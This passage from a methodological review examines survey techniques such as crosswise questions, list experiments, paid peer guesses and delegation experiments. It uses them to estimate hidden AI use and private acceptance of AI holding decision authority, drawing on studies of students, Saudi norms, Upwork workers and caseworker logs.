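Most published results predate these corrections. Atsusaka and Stevenson collected 49 estimates from 21 crosswise studies and recalculated them assuming different levels of carelessness. Many differed significantly from direct questioning only if fewer than 20% of respondents had been careless. A rate of 20% is well within the range that researchers have found.

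### AI in papers, coursework and watermarks

No one appears to have published a randomized-response or crosswise survey on whether people accept AI holding authority. So far, the most obvious AI topic for these methods is hidden use, for example in academic writing. Researchers at Peking University analysed more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 disclosed using AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026). That was one in 40 of the papers they suspected of using it, implying about 3,000 suspected papers, or 4% of the total. The researchers suggest that authors may fear the stigma of admitting it.

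A disclosure statement is a professed answer, since the author's name is on the paper. A crosswise survey of authors could estimate undisclosed AI use without relying on software that guesses which texts are AI-written, and academics should follow the instructions better than most people. But if the true figure were 4% and one author in ten answered at random, the survey's estimate would be 8.6%, so it would need an anchor question.

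Newton's list experiment put the rate of AI cheating on coursework among British students about 13 percentage points higher than a direct question did. If the direct figure were already known precisely, a crosswise survey would need about 420 students for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, compared with nearly 1,900 for a standard list. But if 16% of the students answered the crosswise question at random, enough to produce the false 8% estimate for transplants, about half of the gap would appear even if nobody had concealed anything.

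*Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) applies randomized response to watermarks rather than survey questions. A watermark is a statistical signal that an AI company adds to generated text so that software can later recognise it. Reliable detection exposes individual users, so the paper proposes a noisy signal for estimating totals. Suppose software finds the signal in 75% of AI-written texts and 25% of others. A positive result would then prove little about a particular student's essay, but a university could still use Warner's formula to estimate the share of essays written by AI. Students couldn't distort the estimate by ignoring a card's instructions, as survey respondents can, but they could use a tool that adds no watermark. The estimate would measure students' use of AI, not whether they approve of giving it authority over decisions.

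### When to choose it over a list

The best reason to prefer a crosswise question to a standard list is precision, which matters most when the researcher can't recruit more people. With 300 judges and 25% support, the margin of error is about 11 points for a crosswise question and 23 for a standard list. Judges are also used to carefully reading awkward sentences like those in a crosswise question. The crosswise question protects all of them to a similar degree, whereas a judge who agrees with every statement on a list has no protection.

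Correcting for careless answers removes much of this advantage. With 2,000 respondents, 20% of them careless, the corrected margin is 6 or 7 points, about the same as for a list with opposed control items and attentive respondents. Researchers can also handle random answers more easily with a list, by including a false item for both halves of the sample. Wolter and Diekmann warn that lists can produce false positives too, so this item is as necessary in a list as the anchor is in a crosswise question.

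For the general public, a list is usually better than a crosswise question, especially by telephone, where a crosswise question would require people to remember two statements and compare their answers. A list is also better for questions about AI decisions that can't be appealed, since support is probably so low that a few careless crosswise answers could outnumber the real supporters. A crosswise question with an anchor is better for AI decisions that people can appeal, if support is closer to 25% or 30% and respondents answer in writing. Forced response is hard to recommend for staff surveys about AI tools because it requires innocent employees to say yes to something their employer could punish.

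## Estimating others' views, with and without payment

A survey can ask Ruth, the library assistant, how many people in her town would let an AI system decide benefit claims. Some researchers treat her answer as a clue to her own view, because people may talk more freely about others than about themselves. Others use it to learn whether residents misjudge the town's opinion. Her answer is a good clue to what people privately do or think only if people know their peers well, which is what researchers studying misjudgement are testing.

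### Peers as a stand-in for the respondent

In *Underreporting of AI Use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) asked 338 University of Chicago undergraduates whether they used AI, then whether their peers did. About 60% said they used it themselves, but they put the figure for their peers at about 90%. The survey was anonymous and concerned AI use, not approval of AI holding authority. In the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas argued that the answers about friends should be closer to the truth because students don't feel bad about reporting what their friends do. When pressed for an estimate of actual use, Imas said 90%.

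The University of Chicago's account of the study adds that every respondent belongs to the same population as their peers, so both figures should estimate the same quantity. But as The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, points out, students may be underreporting their own use, overestimating their peers' use, or both. If the 90% is an estimate of the share of students who use AI, these are some of the possibilities:

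| True share using AI | Users who deny it | Error in the figure for peers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 30 points too high |
| 75% | One in five | 15 points too high |
| 90% | One in three | None |

All three rows fit the survey equally well, and a larger sample wouldn't help to choose between them.

The 90% may be the share of respondents who think the typical student uses AI, rather than an estimate of how many students use it. Imas described the question as being about "a representative friend", and The Hechinger Report says that 90% of respondents believed the average student uses AI. If 60% of students use AI, the typical student is a user, and every respondent could truthfully say so. The gap could then appear even if nobody hid their own use or misjudged other students. Asking what percentage of students use AI would avoid this problem.

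The frequency figures are also hard to compare because Imas reports the median answer for peers, four to five days a week, but the most common answer for oneself, zero to one. The 40% who said they never use AI would all fall into the zero-to-one group, so that group could be the largest even if the median user opened a chatbot on most days.

The researchers showed the results to a separate sample of 98 undergraduates and asked them to explain the gap. Most cited shame or fear of seeming incompetent. Some said admitting to AI use was like admitting to being lazy, and one mentioned expulsion. But another thought a small group of heavy users gave everyone else the impression that most students relied on AI.

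This follow-up shows that students find concealment plausible, but it is weak evidence of how common concealment is. The 98 students were explaining other people's answers, so they too were guessing about their peers. Anyone who wrongly believed that nearly everyone uses AI would naturally conclude that the 40% who denied it were lying. So the follow-up's result could have come from the same error it was supposed to rule out.

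Interviews give more direct evidence that students hide their AI use. In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), most of the 19 computing students interviewed described concealing it from classmates and instructors, for example by closing tabs or dimming their screens. Eight were comfortable telling close friends or people who were already using AI openly. Students who hide their screens from classmates may still answer an anonymous survey truthfully. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025) reports that more than a quarter of students admitted to AI cheating in such a survey, and concludes that students aren't shy about it. That conclusion is too strong, because the survey can't show how many others cheated but denied it. Only one of the 15 students offered an interview accepted, which suggests that students' openness depends on the audience.

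Later surveys can't settle what was true in Chicago either. By spring 2026, 84% of students at one university said they used generative AI at least weekly (Henricksen and Gallagher, 2026, *Students still think they write better than GenAI, but not equally*). This is much closer to the Chicago students' figure for their peers than to their figure for themselves. The stigma may have faded, as Imas expected, but use may also have grown, and the universities may differ.

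Students say that their peers drink more than they do. Public health researchers usually interpret this gap in the opposite way from the one in Chicago, concluding that students overestimate their peers' drinking, not that they hide their own. The same pattern appears where nobody has to confess to anything. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) describes research in which people expected others to use AI messaging tools more often than they would themselves. They may have been protecting their image, or they may sincerely have thought they were less inclined than others to take shortcuts.

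Questions about peers have worked well in some other settings. In their *Social Desirability Atlas*, Bursztyn and colleagues describe a study in which people's reports of how their social circle would vote predicted election results better than their own voting intentions did. Each report covers several people, so the improvement need not come from greater candour. Bursztyn and colleagues call the evidence on this method scarce and recommend naming a specific group, such as "your close friends", because "peers" could mean friends, classmates or everyone on campus.

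The direction of a gap may still be informative. Imas expects the gap to reverse in workplaces that encourage AI, where employees might exaggerate their own use but not their colleagues'. If the same questions produced gaps in opposite directions at a firm that promotes AI and one that bans it, a general tendency to overestimate other people's use could not explain both.

### How payment rewards an honest guess

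When researchers want to measure the guess itself, they ask everyone for their own view, then ask what percentage of a named group gave a particular answer, and pay people according to how close their guesses were. Ruth might see the question, "What percentage of the other people taking this survey agreed that an AI system should decide routine disability claims, with appeals going to a human?"

Payment gives Ruth a reason to think about the question and to set aside any wish to make a point. But different payment rules reward different answers. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that the true figure is 30%, a 35% chance that it is 50%, and a 25% chance that it is 70%. The table shows her expected earnings under three rules: $10 for any guess within 5 points, $10 minus 10 cents for each point of error, and $10 minus the squared error divided by 250 (with nothing for errors above 50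 points).

| Ruth's guess | Prize within 5 points | Minus 10 cents a point | Minus squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $4.00 | $8.30 | $7.84 |
| 47% | $3.50 | $8.64 | $9.00 |
| 50% | $3.50 | $8.70 | $8.96 |
| 70% | $2.50 | $7.70 | $6.88 |

If Ruth says 70% because she wants AI decisions to look popular, she loses money under every rule, but her best honest answer depends on the rule. It is 30% under the fixed prize, which rewards the value she thinks most likely (the mode), 50% under the charge per point, which rewards the middle of her beliefs (the median), and 47% under the squared penalty, which rewards their average (the mean). The *Atlas* warns that fixed prizes reveal only the mode. If everyone in town shared Ruth's beliefs and the true figure was 47%, a study with a fixed prize would report that residents underestimated support by 17 points, even though the mean of their beliefs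 was correct.

The squared penalty best suits a study that reports average guesses, but it has drawbacks. Ruth loses only 4 cents by saying 50% instead of 47%, so she has little reason to be precise. Respondents who dislike risk may also move their guesses towards the middle of the range. Complicated rules can confuse people, and Bursztyn and colleagues recommend simple ones.

Many studies use an even simpler method, a prize for whoever comes closest, but this can reward unusual guesses. If Ruth expects nine others to say 30% and nine to say 50%, and tied winners share a $20 prize, a guess of 30% would earn her 80 cents on average, while a guess of 70% would earn $5. Few respondents are likely to reason this way during a survey, but a researcher can remove the incentive by paying each person for their own accuracy.

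In practice, payment seems to matter less than the theory suggests. Bursztyn and Yang (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, reviewed 81 papers containing 434 sets of guesses about other people. Mistakes were common whether or not the researchers had paid for accuracy. The paid and unpaid studies also differed in other ways, so this comparison can't show that payment has no effect. According to the *Atlas*, payment narrowed the gap between American partisans' beliefs about unemployment but had no effect on beliefs about COVID-19. Payment seems most useful when people are tempted to answer a factual question in a way that supports their side.

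### Paying people to predict what others say

The main weakness of paid guesses is the benchmark. To pay for accuracy, a researcher must compare each guess with a known figure, which for opinions is usually the share of respondents who professed the view in the same survey. Respondents who want the money should therefore predict what others say, even if they think many of them are lying.

In the invented town with falsification only, 60 of 100 adults privately accept AI deciding appealable claims, 30 say they do, and everyone knows both figures. Under the squared penalty, Ruth earns $10 for guessing 30% and $6.40 for reporting her correct belief that 60% privately accept it. Her neighbours face the same choice, so the average paid guess will be close to 30%, as it would be in the town where nobody hides their view. Asking about private views without payment could have revealed the difference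 between the two towns.

A respondent who ignores the money creates a different error. If Ruth says 60%, the analyst will record that she overestimated support by 30 points, even though she was right about what her neighbours think. Bursztyn and Yang acknowledge this problem. Nearly all the research they reviewed treats people's own reports as the truth, but where stigma is strong, people's answers about others may be more accurate than their answers about themselves.

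One solution is to compare people's guesses with what others do, rather than with what they say. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024), in *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that 79% said people should try to fight global warming, while the average guess was 61%. Because people may exaggerate their green views, the researchers also asked participants to divide $450 between themselves and a climate charity, and carried out the choices of a random few. Participants underestimated others' donations too. Exaggerated opinions can't easily explain this, because donating could cost participants real money.

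Asking respondents to allow for other people's misreporting is less promising, because Brownback and colleagues' paid predictors did this badly. A respondent may know that her neighbours misreport their views but have little idea by how much.

### Two ways to pay without knowing the truth

The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber devised a coordination method that needs no outside benchmark. Participants read about an action and rate how socially appropriate it is, and those whose rating matches the most common one receive a bonus. For the disability claims, they might rate an agency's decision to let an AI system settle a claim, subject to appeal, on a scale from "very inappropriate" to "very appropriate".

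Suppose Ruth privately considers the decision "somewhat appropriate" but thinks there is a 25% chance that this will be the most common rating and a 60% chance that "somewhat inappropriate" will be. If she gets a $5 bonus for matching the most common rating, reporting her own view would earn her $1.25 on average, while reporting "somewhat inappropriate" would earn her $3. She therefore does best to report the norm as she sees it rather than her own opinion.

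This measures one of Blair and colleagues' conditions for sensitivity bias, the answer that respondents believe their audience prefers. It would be a good preliminary survey before an experiment that compares public and private answers. But it doesn't reveal private attitudes, because participants could all coordinate on "somewhat inappropriate" even if they all privately approved. Adding an unpaid question about each person's own rating would help identify such cases, but those answers would also be professed.

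Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) tries to pay people for their own opinions. Everyone gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The payment depends partly on the accuracy of the prediction and partly on whether the respondent's own answer turns out to be more common than people predicted. The score for the answer is

score = ln(share who gave the answer / average predicted share)

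where ln is the natural logarithm and the average is a geometric mean. If 30% say yes when the average prediction was 20%, each yes earns ln(30/20), or about 0.41 points. If the average prediction for no was 80%, each no earns ln(70/80), or about −0.13.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about others'. Bursztyn and Yang found that people's guesses about others are strongly related to their own views. Ruth, who privately accepts the proposal, might expect 35% of people to say yes but the average prediction to be only 28%, since people who reject it will guess lower. She would then expect to score 0.22 points for yes and −0.10 for no, so she expects a higher score if she answers truthfully. Someone who rejects the proposal would likewise expect "no" to be more common than predicted.

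Ruth earns more by telling the truth in this way only if she expects most other people to answer truthfully. In the town with falsification only, 30% say yes and everyone correctly predicts 30%. Both answers then earn zero, because ln(30/30) and ln(70/70) equal zero, so Ruth has no financial reason to be the first to answer honestly. The serum also doesn't hide her answer from anyone. If she fears that her employer will see it, the bonus would have to outweigh the harm she thinks an honest answer could do her.

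### The Saudi study as a model

The best template for studying second-order beliefs about AI authority is *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020), which studied whether Saudi men misjudge each other's views on women working outside the home. The researchers paid for guesses about those views, used a list experiment to check the benchmark for the guesses, and then observed a choice with real consequences.

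In October 2017, 500 married men aged 18 to 35 came to a hotel in Riyadh in groups of about 30. Each group came from one part of the city, and the average participant knew 15 of the others. They answered on their own phones, with alternate chairs facing the back of the room so that neighbours couldn't see each other's screens. Questions about unemployment insurance and the minimum wage made the survey look like a general one about the labour market. The local company that had participants' names never gave them to the researchers or saw the answers.

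Of these men, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each participant then guessed how many of the other 29 had agreed, and the closest guess in each session won a $20 gift card. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of participants guessed too low. More confident participants were more accurate, as were those who knew more people in the room.

The men may have given the answer they thought an international research team wanted, which would inflate the 87% and mean the guesses were closer to the truth. The researchers tested this in a national online survey of about 1,500 married men. Half answered directly, and 82% agreed. The other half received a list experiment, which gave an estimate of 80%.

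With about 730 men in each half and a standard deviation of 1, the list estimate would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the direct answers could still be modestly biased. But the men guessed roughly 57%, about 25 points below the direct figure. Even if true support were only 70%, the bottom of the interval, they would have underestimated it by 13 points. A list experiment of this size was precise enough to check a misperception this large, though not a gap of 5 or 10 points. Random answering is also an unlikely explanation, since it would have pulled the list estimate down towards 50%.

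The survey also checked whether respondents were predicting dishonest answers. Men who answered directly guessed how many others had said they agreed, with a $50 gift card for the best guess. Men who received the list guessed how many would privately agree. The researchers didn't pay for these guesses because they couldn't check their accuracy. The two sets of guesses were extremely similar, so the men apparently didn't think others were hiding their views. However, the wording and the payment changed together, so their effects could have cancelled out.

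For the behavioural test, every man in the hotel chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched women with jobs. Before choosing, a random half saw how many men in their session had actually supported women's work. Of the uninformed men, 23% signed their wives up, compared with 32% of the informed men. Among those who had guessed too low, the rate was 21% without the information and 34% with it. The information made no significant difference among those who had guessed too high, though the difference between how low and high guessers responded to it could be due to chance.

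Bursztyn and colleagues called the participants again three to five months later. In the informed group, 16% said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the other group. More also said their wives had interviewed for one (6% compared with 1%), but the difference in employment (9% compared with 7%) wasn't statistically significant. The husbands reported these later results themselves, so the choice in the hotel is better behavioural evidence. That choice suggests that beliefs about others affect what people do.

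However, the follow-up doesn't measure private support. Most of the 87% who approved of women working outside the home didn't sign their wives up, even after learning that others agreed with them. A man may think women should be allowed to work and still not need a job service. Similarly, a person may accept AI deciding benefit claims in general but prefer a human caseworker for their own claim.

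In a further survey of 703 men, those who very rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives underestimated support by an average of 40 points, compared with 4 points among those who discussed it very often. Not discussing the subject may keep people misinformed, but people who think they are in a minority may also avoid discussing it. A survey about AI could easily include the same question about how often people discuss the subject.

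The results also depend on the exact question. In *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, surveyed male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh also mostly underestimated support for women's work, but questions about its effects on the family produced markedly different patterns. Misperceptions about AI could vary similarly across the steps of the ladder of authority, so people who misjudge support for AI advice may be right about how few would accept AI decisions without appeal.

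### What people believe others think about AI

Several studies have asked such questions about the use of AI and general attitudes towards it, but not about its authority. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026), published in the *Journal of Applied Social Psychology* in June, combines an online survey of 309 people with three laboratory experiments (261, 247 and 253 participants). People consistently underestimated how positive others' attitudes to AI were. This reduced their own intention to adopt AI, partly by affecting how risky it seemed and how much they expected to gain from it.

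This can be reconciled with the Chicago survey, in which students estimated their peers' AI use to be far higher than their own, because that survey concerned behaviour rather than approval. A student can believe that almost everyone uses ChatGPT and that almost everyone disapproves of it, and would then have a reason both to use AI and to hide it.

The finding about attitudes also depends on what the guesses are compared with. If people exaggerate their enthusiasm for AI when asked about themselves, others will seem to underestimate it even when they guess people's private views correctly. Four samples with the same result make chance an unlikely explanation, but the problem remains if all four relied on professed attitudes. None of the descriptions of the studies mentions a check like the Saudi list experiment.

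*Gaps in Generative AI Adoption* (Incekara-Hafalir and Li, 2025) is a registered plan for an Australian trial. In the first stage, researchers ask 200 university students about their own use of generative AI, how many of their peers use it, and what peers and employers think of it. A few students whose guesses come closest to the average answers receive a bonus. In the second stage, half of 300 other students learn how employers value AI skills. The researchers then ask whether "shadow use" of AI in studying is morally acceptable, both directly and through a list experiment. This measures approval of hidden use, not hidden use itself or attitudes toward AI authority.

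The registry entry lists no results, and the planned sample is too small for the list experiment to give precise estimates. With 150 students seeing each list and a standard deviation of 1, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 23 percentage points. The information would have to change the list estimate by about 65 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The paid guesses should be far more precise, because every student in the first stage gives one and the method adds no noise.

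In *Are they just delegating?*, Albers, Strauß and colleagues (2026) asked 236 German university teachers and students, in almost equal numbers, about six academic tasks such as writing, coding and translating. Participants rated on a five-point scale how often they used AI for each task, and used a slider from 0 to 100 to show how much of the result came from AI. Then, for money, they predicted the other group's answers.

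Students reported using AI more often than teachers did, by an average of 0.35 points on the five-point scale, and rated its contribution about 16 points higher. The paper reports that both groups overestimated each other's use by 1.02 points and each other's delegation by 25.89 points. But these are average absolute errors, which count a guess that is too low the same as one that is too high. Guesses that were right on average could still produce an average absolute error of 26 points if their standard deviation was about 32.

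The actual overestimates were probably smaller, at least among students. Albers and colleagues say that students expected teachers to use AI about as much as they themselves did, which fits the wider finding that people's guesses about others follow their own behaviour. If they did, students overestimated teachers' use by roughly the difference between the groups, 0.35 points for frequency and 16 points for delegation. Teachers, by contrast, predicted very high use by students.

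The payments were only loosely tied to accuracy. For delegation, a student earned €1 if their average prediction across tasks came within 5 points of the teachers' average, and €9 if it matched exactly. Teachers earned €5 or €9 for a charity. Because the bonus depended on the average, someone who guessed 30 points too high for writing and 30 too low for translating could still win it. A bonus based on one randomly chosen task would have given people a reason to be accurate about each task.

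Albers and colleagues also acknowledge that their benchmark is self-reported. If students understated how much of their writing came from AI, teachers' high predictions were more accurate than they appear. The samples may also be unusual. Only about one in nine of the 1,091 teachers who began the survey stayed in the final sample, and the students came from Prolific after recruitment through universities fell short. The study measures whether people delegate tasks to AI, which is different from whether they approve of AI holding authority.

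No published study appears to have paid people to guess how many others would accept AI holding decision authority. The nearest evidence is Caro-Burnett and Kaneko's question about what society thinks of autonomous cars making ethical decisions. A study on benefit claims could follow the Saudi design, with half of the respondents answering directly and guessing what others said, and the other half receiving a list and guessing what others privately think. With 2,000 respondents and a standard list, the estimate of private acceptance would have a margin of error of about 9 points, which is precise enough to confirm a misperception as large as the Saudi one. But if respondents guessed 25% and the list put private acceptance at 30%, the study couldn't show that they were wrong.

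## Comparing what people delegate with what they say they accept

Paid guesses are still answers to survey questions. Researchers can also compare what people say with their revealed use, meaning what they delegate to AI in logged activity or in choices with real consequences. Suppose Ruth, the library assistant, tells a pollster that only humans should decide benefit claims but sends her brother's claim to an AI system when she has the option. Her choice seems to be better evidence than her answer because it is harder to fake when her family has to live with the result. But it doesn't directly measure her private attitude. She may pick the AI only because the queue for a caseworker is four months long, and she may choose differently if her neighbours can see.

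### What has to match

A gap between use and acceptance is informative only if both figures concern the same task, the same level of authority and the same people, and if the behaviour has real consequences. A comparison of chatbot use with opposition to AI judges meets almost none of these conditions. The 51% of Americans who had researched topics with AI and the 10% who thought it better than professionals at judging court cases come from different polls. The levels of authority also differ, because a defendant can't ignore a sentence the way someone looking up a recipe can ignore a chatbot's answer.

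Comparing what people delegate with what they say they accept requires matching the AI's level of authority as well as the task. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before, each of whom rated nine scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life. In their written comments, they often wanted the AI to do much of the work while a person stayed involved, oversaw it or had the final say. A log of these people's activity could accurately show AI doing nearly everything, even if a poll accurately showed that they opposed letting AI decide.

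A gap between what people delegate and what they say they accept can also appear when the two figures come from different groups. Suppose a fifth of adults subscribe to an AI service, and 60% of subscribers would let it settle their insurance claims, compared with 20% of everyone else. A national poll would find 28% acceptance. If the company then reports that 60% of its customers let the AI settle their claims, the public will seem to be hiding 32 points of support, even though everyone answered honestly and acted on their answer.

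Finally, people can state a preference without accepting its drawbacks. Ruth can insist on a caseworker for an imaginary claim without waiting four months for one. If the real choice involves a delay, the survey question has to mention it.

### Paying people to live with their choice

Paid delegation experiments meet most of these conditions because participants choose who will make a decision that binds them. Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, ran one online with 212 people, nearly all of them students, from a subject pool at the University of Hamburg. Of these, 192 had to choose between a human and an algorithm, and the other 20 served as the human decision-makers.

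Participants first earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a reasoning puzzle, which stood for luck, effort and talent. The researchers then paired them, showed them what each had earned, and asked each whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the money. The human was a stranger who was paid a flat €10 and told to make a fair decision. The algorithm followed the answers of 506 people in an earlier survey about fair divisions. For example, 76% of those people had left one kind of inequality alone, so the algorithm left it alone with 76% probability.

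If both members of a pair wanted the same decision-maker, they got it. Otherwise, each person's choice had an equal chance of taking effect. Everyone did this six times with different partners, and one randomly chosen round counted for pay. Nobody could appeal, so the decision-maker had the highest level of authority on the ladder, but the stakes were small, with participants earning an average of €8.72.

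Participants chose the algorithm in 733 of 1,152 choices, or 64%. Those choices aren't independent, since each person made six, but even if everyone had made the same choice all six times, the 95% interval would run from about 57% to 70%. Chugunova and Luhan had expected people to prefer the algorithm only where they feared a biased human. To test this, they told some groups that the human would know which of two paintings each participant preferred, a detail that has led people to favour their own side in other experiments. The algorithm's share was almost the same with this information (63.9%) as without it (63.3%).

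Participants mostly chose the algorithm, but after seeing the results they rated human decisions about a quarter of a point fairer than the algorithm's on a seven-point scale, controlling for what was decided. The difference is small, but an analyst who had only the choices would have missed it.

The choice is also ambiguous. Participants knew that the algorithm drew on several hundred people's views, while the human was one stranger, so some may have chosen the algorithm because it reflected many people's opinions, not because it was a machine. Chugunova and Luhan point out that participants' willingness to take risks was unrelated to their choice, which suggests they weren't simply avoiding an unpredictable stranger. But someone who doesn't mind risk may still prefer the majority's idea of fairness. A better test would have participants choose between the algorithm and a human who applies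 the same survey results.

*On Preferring People to Algorithms* (Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) reports surveys of nationally representative samples in six countries, with a strong majority in each preferring human decision-makers. This finding and the Hamburg result can both be right, because the tasks, people and consequences all differ. Kaiser and colleagues asked about ten decisions that typically involved serious risks, while the Hamburg students were dividing a few euros. The contrast does not by itself show that people profess one thing and choose another when money is at stake.

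The Hamburg experiment did not include a direct question that matched the choice participants made. The closest item asked whether humans or AI are better at making fair and just decisions. Each extra point towards humans on a five-point scale was associated with a rise of roughly 4 percentage points in the chance of choosing the human, but this link was statistically weak. To measure a gap properly, a researcher could randomly assign half of the participants to make the binding choice and the other half to say what they would choose, with the same wording for both groups. With one choice each, about 720 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points.

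### Choosing an AI interviewer for a real job

A much larger experiment had higher stakes but gave the AI no more authority. In *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), a recruitment firm randomly assigned applicants for real customer service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, reports that the firm randomised 67,056 applications and assigned 53,660 of them directly to either a human or the AI. That leaves about 13,400 with a choice, and nearly four in five of these applicants chose the AI, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

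This is strong evidence that people will talk to an AI when a job depends on it. It shows little about whether they accept AI authority, because human recruiters evaluated every interview and made every hiring decision. An applicant who likes the AI interviewer may still want a person to judge the interview. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two other studies in which applicants reacted better to an organisation when a human manager reviewed an AI's rejection. That review is close to the appeal step on the ladder.

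Asking an AI for advice is even further from giving it authority. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out the winner's decision. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how they divided the money. A sincere preference for AI advice may therefore not affect behaviour, let alone imply a wish to let AI make the decision.

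### When an evaluator can see who relied on AI

An audience can affect people's choices as well as their survey answers. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this by hiring 450 American freelancers on the job platform Upwork in July 2025. Each worker categorised 50 blurred images, choosing from 16 options such as "bear" and "bicycle". After each first choice, the software showed an AI recommendation, and workers who disagreed with it could keep their original answer or switch. Workers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time.

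The job paid $10, and 30% of workers would be offered the chance to repeat it for $20, partly on the advice of a human resources specialist. Almog randomly assigned workers to a private or a public group. The specialist could see only the final accuracy of workers in the private group, but could also see how often those in the public group had switched to the AI's answer. All workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to pick whoever would be most accurate at the same AI-assisted task. The AI, the task and the pay were identical, so a difference between the groups had to come from how workers expected to look to the specialist.

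Workers switched in 30.5% of cases in private and 26.2% when the specialist could see, a fall of 4.3 percentage points, or about two switches per worker over the 50 images. When the specialist could see, their accuracy also fell, from 79.1% to 76.4%, and they took about 10% longer over their first answers, which were no better.

Almog's model shows why this happens. Let *k* be the chance that the AI is right and *c* the worker's confidence in their own answer. If nobody can see the switches, the worker does best to switch whenever *c* is below *k*. If the evaluator can see them and dislikes reliance on AI, the worker should switch only when

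*c* < *k* − *d*

where *d* is the penalty for an extra switch, measured in correct answers. With *k* at 85% and *d* at 0.1, a worker who is 80% sure keeps their own answer and gives up 5 points of expected accuracy to look better. If evaluators reward reliance instead, *d* is negative and workers switch too often. Accuracy suffers in both cases, so it is the change in switching that shows which way the pressure runs.

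The workers' fears were realistic, at least about each other. Almog asked some of those who returned for the second job to rate other workers' profiles, and paid them according to how accurate their eventual partner was. They still marked people down for relying on AI. Three extra switches lowered a rating slightly more than one wrong answer did, so *d* is a little over one-third. A worker who expected this penalty would overrule an AI that is right 85% of the time whenever they were more than about 50% sure of their own answer.

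To find out what workers thought relying on AI would signal, Almog let them choose a sentence praising their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement for the public feedback on their profile. Workers who believed the feedback would also reveal whether they used AI more than average were more than twice as likely to choose confidence. When asked, about 30% of them wanted the information about their AI use removed. Almog then left it out for everyone. Another group knew the specialist had received assurances that all the candidates had good records, but this didn't reduce the effect.

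Observational data rarely separate these motives so well. Almog cites research in which judges changed how they used algorithmic recommendations when public scrutiny increased. But scrutiny of judges rises near elections, when their career incentives change too.

The 4.3-point fall concerns the use of advice, because a human made the final choice for every image. A researcher could adapt the design to study decision authority by letting workers choose whether an AI decides a batch of cases without review, and varying whether their manager learns of that choice.

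### Joining usage logs to survey answers

A usage log can record people's behavior for months, while an experiment captures one session. Suppose an AI system drafts decisions on routine disability claims and caseworkers sign them. For each claim, the log would record which caseworker handled it, when the draft appeared, whether the caseworker opened the file, what they changed and when they signed. Researchers would then survey the same caseworkers on whether the AI should settle routine claims without a signature, subject to appeal.

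The log can reveal whether the agency has moved from the second step of the ladder to the third in practice, which makes the behaviour comparable with the survey question. These are invented results for 1,000 caseworkers:

| | Say AI should settle routine claims | Say it shouldn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually sign without opening the file | 250 | 150 | 400 |
| Usually open the file | 150 | 450 | 600 |
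| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The totals alone show no gap, since 40% of caseworkers delegate and 40% approve. Matching each caseworker's behavior to their answer shows that 300 act against their stated view, half of them in each direction. The 150 who sign unread files but object to AI authority may have too many drafts to read, and aren't necessarily hiding anything. The next step is to look at their caseloads and ask them why they sign.

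Company studies of chatbot logs cover far more people but usually don't include a survey of which AI decisions those people say they accept. They sort conversations by whether the user hands over a whole task, such as "write this report", or works through it with the AI. This helps show who does the work, but not who makes the decision. A user who hands over a whole report may rewrite it afterwards in a program that the AI company can't see. After an hour of discussing a job applicant with a chatbot, another user may accept whatever it recommends.

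These logs also tend to count tasks rather than people. If 10 heavy users each hand over 54 whole tasks and 90 light users each share four, whole handovers make up 60% of the logged tasks, even though 90% of the users never hand over a whole task. A survey records one answer per person, so researchers need to reduce the log to one score per person before comparing the two.

Joining the data also requires a way to match each person's answers to their records. Because the answers can then be traced to the people who gave them, they measure professed attitudes, even if the form looks private. An outside organisation could do the matching and delete the names, but people would have to trust it, and those with the most to hide are the most likely to refuse. Suppose 60% of staff agree to the matching and 5% of them misreport their use of AI, compared with 30% of those who refuse. The joined data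 would show 5% misreporting, when the true rate among all staff was 15%.

Almog's result applies here too. Staff who know their employer reads the logs may rely on AI less at their desks or use a chatbot on their own phones, which the company's log doesn't record. A researcher should record who could see the log and whether staff knew, just as a pollster records whether an interviewer was present.

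### Using something without approving of it

Even perfect records of use would not settle what people approve of. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, asked 197 people about AI applications that could do professional jobs or help with their health. Each person considered five applications and answered separately whether each should be developed and whether they would use it. The researchers scored yes as 1 and no as −1. Converted to percentages, some of the average scores are:

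| AI application | Should be developed | Would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition planner | 93% | 85% |
| IT support specialist | 83% | 89% |
| Medical advice before seeing a doctor | 67% | 62% |
| Telemarketer | 63% | 46% |
| Elementary school teacher | 38% | 43% |

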